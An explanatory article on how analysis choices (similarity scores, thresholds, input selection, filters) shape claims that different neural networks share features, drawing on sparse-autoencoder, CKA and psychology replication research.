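# Researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability findings and claims of universality

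## Background: features, dictionaries and researcher degrees of freedom

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting or analysing data that a competent researcher could reasonably make in more than one way. Three psychologists introduced the term in 2011 to explain how honest researchers in their field could keep publishing effects that did not exist. The same problem occurs in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers often report that different networks, or different training runs, contain the same features, and they usually support this with a percentage or a picture. The percentage depends on the inputs, the similarity score, how similar two things must be to count as the same, and other settings that the data do not determine.

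### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model computes one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In Pythia-70M, one of the small language models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an activation has 512 entries. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what they stand for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

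Splitting an activation into parts is already difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neurons would otherwise seem the natural parts, since each one supplies one entry of the activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

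Researchers would like to study features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a legal term in a sentence. Olah and colleagues proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted mix of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are present at once, a network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, with little interference. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks do this, which would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret.

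Weights connect features in one layer to features in the next. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers judge to produce a given behaviour. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector uses window detectors for the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors for the lower part.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and only a few are present at once, a researcher can try to recover them by looking for a short list of directions that adds up to each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls SAEs the dominant tool for dealing with muddled neurons. In roughly the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE takes an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

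$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \quad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \quad \text{(decoder)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is, in the simplest case, the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. Each learned unit $i$ is a latent. Its row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active and how strongly ($a_i$), and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. The full set of latents in one trained SAE is its dictionary. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

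$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \alpha \sum_i |a_i|$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity, which pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$, and a dictionary has three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the encoder offsets are −5, −5 and 0, and the decoder offset is zero. Before ReLU, the latents have values 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 5. The reconstruction is exact, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The other two latents could also reconstruct the activation exactly,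 with strengths 3 and 4, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the single latent. A dictionary without the direction (0.6, 0.8) could still reconstruct this activation exactly, but it would use two latents instead of one.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes recent SAEs with 10,000 to 100,000 latents, of which hundreds are active at a time. Designs also vary. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold. Researchers have no agreed test for which of these dictionaries is the right one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working, and reported finding nothing satisfactory.

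Researchers mostly learn what a latent captures by reading the text on which it is active. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the activation mainly lowered the network's prediction of "s" as the next token, as expected if the latent detects the apostrophe in "let's". It does not fire on all apostrophes, and two other latents cover different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". Whether the network has one apostrophe feature or three is partly a matter of judgement, so it helps to use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property that the unit may or may not capture, though much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

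A seed is the number that fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues document that changing the seed alone can also change which latents an SAE learns.

### Why people want universality to be true

Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features, circuits or arrangement of inputs. Olah and colleagues presented it as speculative in 2020. They had found curve detectors and detectors for places where fine texture meets coarse in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that comparing networks by correlation can mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will tend to fire on the same images even though they are different features.

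If universality holds, work on one model carries over to the next. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once and consult for every new network. If universality mostly fails, they wrote, the field would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Sharkey and colleagues write that one of the field's goals is to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition. A monitor that relies on one model's features is much more useful if the successor model has them too. Universality also bears on the scientific question of whether features are really what networks consist of or only a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues left this question open, but took their own universality results to suggest that features have some existence beyond the individual model. Researchers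 therefore have several reasons to hope they find a high degree of universality, and that hope can bias the choices they make when measuring it.

### How open choices produce false findings

The evidence for that danger comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and listed typical examples: whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. In about 30 articles from one journal, they found that researchers who discarded implausibly fast reactions used different cutoffs: 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the fastest 2.5%, or two standard deviations from the mean. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a result can justify whichever one produces it.

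Simmons and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how much researcher degrees of freedom raise the false-positive rate. Psychologists conventionally accept an effect when the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no effect exists, is below .05, which should limit false positives to 5%. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples with no effect, starting with 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached significance.

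| Choice left open | False positives at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures: test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test, then add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size together | 14.4% |
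| The same two plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 14.3% for three tests. The three tests on two correlated outcome measures are not independent, so their combined false positive rate is only 9.5%. Combining all four choices multiplies the number of available analyses, and the resulting 60.7% in the table is about what 18 independent tests would give. Even at the stricter threshold of p < .01, 21.5% of the samples still yielded a false positive when all four choices were open.

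The researchers then demonstrated this with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040). A song cannot change a date of birth, so the result is false. Everything in the report was true, but it left out much of the study. There had been 34 participants and a third song. The students had also answered many other questions, including their political orientation, the square root of 100 and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank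 to 20.3 against 21.2 (p = .33).

The demonstration was deliberate, but it relied on common practices. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, freely admitted to dropping measures or conditions to reach significance. People saw this as a minor wrong, like jaywalking, but simulations convinced the three that it was closer to robbing a bank.

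### The garden of forking paths

Researcher degrees of freedom can be a problem even for someone who runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a statistical test on data $y$ as $T(y; \phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the choices about exclusions, coding, control variables and comparisons. A researcher can fix $\phi$ before seeing the data, or run many tests and report the best, $T(y; \phi_{\text{best}}(y))$, which is what most people mean by fishing or "p-hacking". In a third case, $T(y; \phi(y))$, the researcher runs a single test, but its details would have been different had the data been different. Gelman and Loken think this is what usually happens. When critics point to the forking choices, the researchers hear an accusation of fishing and reply, sincerely, that they ran only one analysis.

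The reply does not help, because a p-value is the frequency of a result at least this strong across hypothetical repetitions of the study in which no effect exists, and it is correct only if the researcher would have run the same analysis in every repetition. Gelman and Loken's example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test when the questions concern health care or the military. A difference that appears only among men fits the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so does one that appears only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. Suppose that no effect exists, and that the researcher looks at both groups and tests only the one with the stronger pattern. The p-value from this single test will be below .05 whenever either group's would have been, which for two independent groups happens with probability $1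 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. The false-positive rate nearly doubles even though the researcher has done nothing that feels like cheating.

*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, 2014) describes a study in which Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, statistically significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with the analysis settled beforehand. If the effect was as large as first estimated, the replication had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = .59.

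### What is different in interpretability

Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter less where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Interpretability researchers can run millions of tokens through a network and record every activation, but a large sample removes only sampling noise. In the toy dictionary above, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose they came from two different SAEs. A researcher who counts latents as the same feature above a cosine of 0.7 would record a match, one who requires 0.9 would not, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

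Interpretability findings also often have no p-value to distort. Simmons and colleagues could say exactly how much researchers' choices inflated the error rate because it was supposed to be 5%. There is no expected rate for the percentage of latents that have a counterpart in another network, and a row of similar-looking curve detectors gives readers even less to compare against. Readers must judge for themselves whether the percentage is high. A sceptic about universality also has as much room to find a low number as an enthusiast has to find a high one.

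*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that the main problem is not noise but that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, as the one-latent and two-latent descriptions of (3, 4) do. The method's settings then determine which explanation the researcher sees. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses detected responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects similar results for neural networks, including SAEs that yield apparently interpretable latents from networks with random weights. An ordinary statistical correction removes some of these artefacts, but those that arise from competing explanations remain. That diagnosis seems right for dictionaries, though one has to measure how much it matters for a given universality claim.

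A psychologist who wants to know whether a finding survives a different design has to recruit new participants, but an interpretability researcher has the whole system at hand and can reuse stored activations. Trying another similarity cutoff takes almost no computing, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several useful control tests need one forward pass through the network or less. New dictionaries take more computing, since each requires a training run. Someone who wants a particular percentage can therefore try dozens of settings in an afternoon and report one, but a critic with access to the same model can also try them and publish all the results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) planned more than 18,000 variants of one analysis of a small language model. At that scale, a single author can feasibly do a multiverse analysis, which reports a result under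 every defensible set of choices.

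## Stating which kind of universality is claimed

Before choosing inputs or a similarity score, a researcher has to decide what "the same features" will mean. The phrase covers at least six different claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. A claim also needs to specify which differences between models it covers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out that universality always holds or fails across some particular change, such as a new seed, a larger model, different training data or a different architecture. They assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so models with different architectures are unlikely to share features that models with different seeds don't.

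### Six things that two networks can share

| What the networks share | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Units: a single neuron or latent in one network corresponds to a single one in the other | Units without a one-to-one partner, or partners no better than arbitrary mixes of neurons |
| Activation pattern: some unit in the other network is active on the same inputs | Inputs on which one unit is active and its supposed counterpart is not |
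| Causal effect: the counterparts do the same thing to the output | Removing or boosting each unit changes the two outputs differently |
| Subspace: small groups of units cover the same directions, though the individual units differ | Units in one network that no weighted mix of a few units in the other can predict |
| Arrangement: inputs that are close together in one network are close together in the other | Pairs of inputs that are close in one network and far apart in the other |
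| Algorithm: the networks compute the output by the same steps | Different intermediate steps that lead to the same output |

Two layers can arrange inputs identically even when their individual neurons correlate only weakly. Suppose that a layer in network B is a rotated copy of a layer in network A, so that each of B's 16 neurons is an equal mix of A's 16 neurons, with plus and minus signs that keep the mixes at right angles. Rotation preserves distances, so the two layers arrange all inputs identically, and a linear map turns one into the other without error. But if A's neurons vary independently and by the same amount, each neuron in B has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with its best partner in A. At any cutoff above 0.25, none of the neurons would count as universal, even though the arrangement of inputs is perfectly universal.

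Matching activation patterns also do not show that two latents have the same causal effect. Latents in two networks could both be active on apostrophes while only one raises the probability of "s" as the next token. Testing this requires intervening on both networks.

Gurnee and colleagues use a coarser vocabulary. They call the claim about units "implementation universality" and distinguish it from representational universality (the networks hold the same information), algorithmic universality (they follow the same steps) and functional universality (they produce the same outputs for the same inputs). They add that all four are usually matters of degree.

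### Units and subspaces in image networks

The main claims about universality up to 2024 differ in which of the six they concern. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) began with units in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers, closely based on AlexNet, from different random starting weights, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded each unit's activations over the ImageNet validation images and computed its Pearson correlation with every unit in the same layer of another network. This correlation is 1 when two units rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

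In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% had no such match. The share of units with a match therefore ranged from 8% to 83% within a single pair of networks, depending on the layer.

These percentages depend on the 0.5 cutoff, which Li and colleagues call modest, and on looking for partners only in the same layer. The pairing rule also matters, as Li and colleagues found when they compared letting units share a best partner with forcing one-to-one pairs. Both rules gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. One possible reason is that one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces while another uses five, which leaves one unit to pair with something almost unrelated. The choice of correlation mattered little,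 since seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a weighted sum of a few units in one network could predict a unit in the other. This took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the individual units that span them. The prediction results support this for the first two layers. In the three later layers, prediction was poor even when the map from one network to the other could use every unit, with an error of 0.484 in the fifth layer against 0.170 in the first. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers really differed or whether the map had trained badly.

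Olah and colleagues stated the best-known form of the universality hypothesis in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This claim covers far more than agreement across random seeds, and it does not specify how to measure whether features or circuits are analogous. They wrote that curve detectors appeared in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined. That finding depends on which models count as non-trivial, how carefully someone examines them, and what counts as a curve detector. A capable vision network without curve detectors would be evidence against the claim, unless its defenders could classify the network as trivial.

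Olah and colleagues were strict about what counts as a curve detector. They excluded units that respond to circles, spirals or sharp corners, and they set out seven tests. These included generating images that excite the unit as much as possible, showing it synthetic curves at different angles, reading the detection method off the weights, and rebuilding the detector by setting weights by hand. The tests cover activation pattern, causal effect and algorithm. They were applied to InceptionV1, so they establish what the units do in that network. If the units in the other networks passed the same seven tests, that would be much better evidence of universality than a set of similar pictures.

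### One algorithm built from different parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose a task small enough that they could try to work out the whole algorithm. They distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that the models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

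Their networks learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects. The simplest case is addition on a clock with 113 hours. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network does this in three steps:

1. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into rotations by the angles $2\pi k a/113$ and $2\pi k b/113$, for some whole number $k$.
2. It multiplies the two rotation matrices, which gives a rotation by $2\pi k(a+b)/113$.
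3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Any $k$ from 1 to 56 works, and a network can use several at once and add their scores. Other groups have their own sets of matrices in place of rotations. Mathematicians call each basic set an irreducible representation, and Chughtai and colleagues treat each one as a feature.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each, and found this algorithm in all of them, but the choice of matrices varied. Over 50 seeds on the group of reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two sets of matrices, typically the same two, but some learned other sets or more than two. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, consistently learned fewer sets than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.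 Chughtai and colleagues took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Both verdicts depend on the level of description. Every network in the study fits the description "multiplies matrices and scores the answers", but only some fit the more specific "uses these two sets of matrices". The study also sets a numerical cutoff, counting a set as learned if the scores it predicts correlate above 0.005 with the network's actual outputs. The cutoff hardly matters in the main example, where two sets had correlations of 0.509 and 0.767 and all the others had zero.

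### Neurons and latents in language models

Gurnee and colleagues returned to single units, this time in replications of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each of two model sizes they compared five seeds with the same architecture and training data, which they describe as the most favourable conditions for finding universality. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and gave each neuron $i$ in model $a$ an excess correlation:

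$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of the other four models, and the first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$. The second term is the same maximum after a random matrix mixes the neurons in each layer of $m$. Subtracting it removes the similarity that would remain if individual neurons had no special status.

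Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation (its best correlation minus a baseline) was above 0.5, and acknowledged that "there is no principled threshold". In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%). The figure was similar for Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.16% for the small GPT-2. This threshold is stricter than a plain correlation of 0.5. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.25 would fail, whereas Li and colleagues would have counted it as matched. The difference between 1.3% and the 83% in Li and colleagues' first layer therefore does not show that language models are less universal than image models.

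The headline figure also depends on averaging over four models and on allowing several neurons to share a partner. The averaging probably matters less than the cutoff, because among universal neurons the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studied how such neurons emerge during training. It kept the 0.5 cutoff but used 5 million tokens and compared models one pair at a time, so a neuron can be universal with respect to one model and not another.

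*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) changed both the unit and the range of comparison. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba, a model of similar size that carries information forward in a running state. Mamba has no attention heads, which transformers use to move information between tokens. Neurons compared directly showed almost no similarity. Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

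| Comparison with Pythia's latents | Mean of the highest correlations |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that most features are similar in Pythia and Mamba. Their best evidence is the comparison with a second Pythia model, trained from a different seed, because more than 60% of latents matched Mamba about as well as they matched that model. If similarity required near-identical activation patterns, most features would not qualify, because only a little over 30% of Pythia latents had a Mamba match scoring above 0.95.

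Several other choices contribute to the 0.74. One Mamba latent can be the best match for any number of Pythia latents. The search runs only from Pythia to Mamba, and reversing it gives higher scores, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple latents. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia latent has 589,824 candidates in Mamba but 294,912 in the second Pythia model. Adding candidates can raise the highest score but cannot lower it.

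The score also favours simple features. Wang and colleagues read the matched pairs and found that those with correlations near 1 were mostly active on single tokens, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Pairs that captured more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two latents shared a theme but differed in how strongly they responded to each example. Latents below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A high average could therefore reflect many shared single-token features and be little evidence that the abstract features a safety monitor might need are also shared.

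The same study includes a claim about algorithms. After a text containing A followed by B, language models tend to predict B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues replaced parts of Mamba's computation with values from an altered text and measured how much worse it predicted B. They concluded that Mamba uses the same algorithm as transformers, storing each token together with the one before it and looking the pair up later. They also found that Mamba writes this information into its state one token later than it needs to, which they could not explain. As with the group operations, the two models share an algorithm only when it is described coarsely. Wang and colleagues did not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

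### A stronger and a weaker sentence from the same data

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, made a claim about arrangement, but of features instead of inputs. Even if two dictionaries contain different latents, they proposed, the latents may stand in similar relations to one another. They first paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most. They then compared the positions of the paired decoder directions using two scores:

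- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the weighted mixes of each dictionary's main directions that correlate best with each other, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each dictionary, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open language models, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Random pairings scored 0.009 and 0.0004. Both of the following sentences fit these results:

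- Stronger: the two models organise their features in a highly similar way, with a score of 0.70 against 0.009 for random pairings.
- Weaker: among the minority of latent pairs that passed the filters, the distances between latents in one model only weakly predict the distances in the other.

In their abstract, Lan and colleagues come close to the stronger sentence, reporting "high similarities for SAE feature spaces across various LLMs". They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they describe the RSA similarity as relatively weak, and in an appendix they write that many parts of the feature spaces are dissimilar. SVCCA can be high when one space is a stretched version of the other, but stretching changes the distances that RSA compares. Which sentence is better depends on whether "the same arrangement" includes distances.

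The filters deserve as much attention as the scores. Lan and colleagues dropped latents whose strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, and pairs whose strongest activations had no keyword in common. They also removed matches in which several latents shared a partner. In the main experiments, about 20% of pairs typically remained. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35, although scores for most other layer pairs changed much less and a few fell. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94.

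There is a case for the punctuation filter. Two latents may both be active on exclamation marks, one because the sentence contained a name and the other because it mentioned food, so pairing them would be a mistake. Lan and colleagues also ran a control: when they filtered out seven randomly chosen tokens instead, the score stayed at 0.73. However, they say they put the one-to-one results in the main text because most of those scores were slightly higher. This is the kind of data-dependent choice that Gelman and Loken warned about. Lan and colleagues disclosed it and published both sets of results, so readers can see how much it mattered.

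Their results also show that latents with matching activation patterns are not necessarily arranged in the same way. Some sets of pairs had a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. This is also a claim about arrangement, so counting matched latents cannot confirm or refute it.

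### Axes along which a finding may generalise

All of these studies ask whether networks share something. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what a researcher who has found a mechanism in one model is entitled to expect in others. He proposes five axes along which the finding might carry over:

| Axis | What would carry over to another model |
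|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job |
| Positional | The component sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | It appears at the same point in training |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies the same region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as further ways to describe how alike they are. The six claims above omit several of these axes, including when and where a component appears.

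His test case was the "1-back" attention head, which directs attention from each token to the one immediately before it. He studied nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Across sentences from ten English stories, he averaged the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token, and he followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

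These heads appeared at similar times, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. The curves of 1-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The timing of the rise is more informative. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier, and it rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

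Trott measured only where the heads direct attention, so the study does not establish that they have the same function in each model. He did examine some of his analysis choices. He dated the onset of 1-back attention by averaging over a range of thresholds instead of picking one. He also repeated the analysis with a different measure, the ratio of 1-back attention to each token's attention to itself. The developmental results were qualitatively identical, but the positional results were not, so the evidence about when these heads appear is stronger than the evidence about where they appear.

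## Choosing the inputs and the similarity score for whole representations

To test whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way, a researcher runs the inputs through both, records each network's activation for each input, and computes a score for how similar the two sets of activations are. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) put the number of available methods at over 100. Researchers have argued at length about which score to use, but much less about which inputs to use.

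### Linear CKA step by step

The most popular score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought to the comparison of networks. Let $X$ be a table of activations from the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. The linear version of CKA takes four steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs.
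2. Compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large when both inputs move the activation away from the average in the same direction.
3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$ and add up the products. The sum is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.
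4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, so that the score lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities. Both tables have one row and one column per input, so the networks can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a network's activations leaves its table unchanged, so the rotated copy in the previous section, whose neurons had correlations of only 0.25 with their best partners, would have a CKA of exactly 1 with the original.

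### What the rival scores leave out

Each score is unaffected by certain differences between networks, and a researcher who chooses it treats those differences as irrelevant.

| Score | Computation | Differences that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Cosine between the tables $K$ and $L$ | Rotation, reflection, and scaling all activations by one factor |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Rank correlation between the distances $d^X_{ij}$ and $d^Y_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs | Anything that preserves the order of the distances, including rotation and uniform scaling if the distance is Euclidean |
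| Procrustes distance | $\min_R \lVert Y - XR \rVert^2$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection | Rotation and reflection, and also scaling if the researcher first normalises both tables |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Average correlation between the best-matched weighted mixes of neurons | Any invertible linear map |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks | Anything that leaves each input's neighbours in place |

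Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons that vary equally, and a second network has the same two neurons but with one multiplied by 10. CCA gives a perfect 1, because stretching is a linear map, while linear CKA gives 0.71. Both scores are valid, since they measure different kinds of similarity. But CCA is too permissive for some purposes, because once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two networks.

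Two common variants of CCA are SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues used, and PWCCA, which gives more weight to mixes that account for more of the activity. Linear predictivity, a related but looser measure, is how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from the other's.

### How far a few inputs can move the score

When each layer has a single neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Suppose that over five inputs the first neuron has values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0, and the second has 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0. They are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If the fifth value is changed to 10 for both neurons, the centred values are (−1, −3, −1, −3, 8) and (−1, −1, −3, −3, 8). Their dot product is 80 and each has a squared length of 84, so CKA is $(80/84)^2 = 0.91$. Increasing this shared fifth value further brings CKA arbitrarily close to 1, even though the neurons are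 still uncorrelated on the other four inputs.

Moving an input in only one network lowers CKA instead. If each network has one neuron, and both neurons have values 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0 on the same five inputs, CKA is 1. Changing the last value to 10 in one network lowers it to 0.05.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how low the score can go. Take two identical sets of $n$ activations and move one input ever further away in one of them. Linear CKA then tends to

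$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average } \lVert x \rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is that input's original activation and $D$ is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs, an input of average size and $D = 100$, the limit is about 0.001. In a small image classifier, Davari and colleagues had to move a single image a long way to get a low score. Moving a whole class of images lowered it much faster, even when they chose a direction that let the same linear classifier sort both sets of activations with over 90% accuracy.

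Language models naturally produce extreme activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over all the tokens of a text and found that almost any two words, including randomly paired ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. One early token caused this, and the researchers had to exclude the first position to get meaningful results. If two models both give first tokens extreme activations, a study that includes those tokens could find a CKA near 1 regardless of how the models process the rest of the text. A researcher could defend excluding these tokens, or including them because their activations are part of what the models compute.

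Researchers also have to choose how many inputs to use. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable with 10,000 images. A version of CKA that counts only very close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on the choice of images.

Davari and colleagues also retrained the classifier to keep its outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version in which all layers scored as highly similar reached 85.5%, and one in which they scored as dissimilar reached 85.4%. Other versions had grids of scores that looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, and none fell below 85.3%. In the version with similar layers, they found that training had pushed the representations of a group of images from a single class far from the rest,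 much as their theorem suggests.

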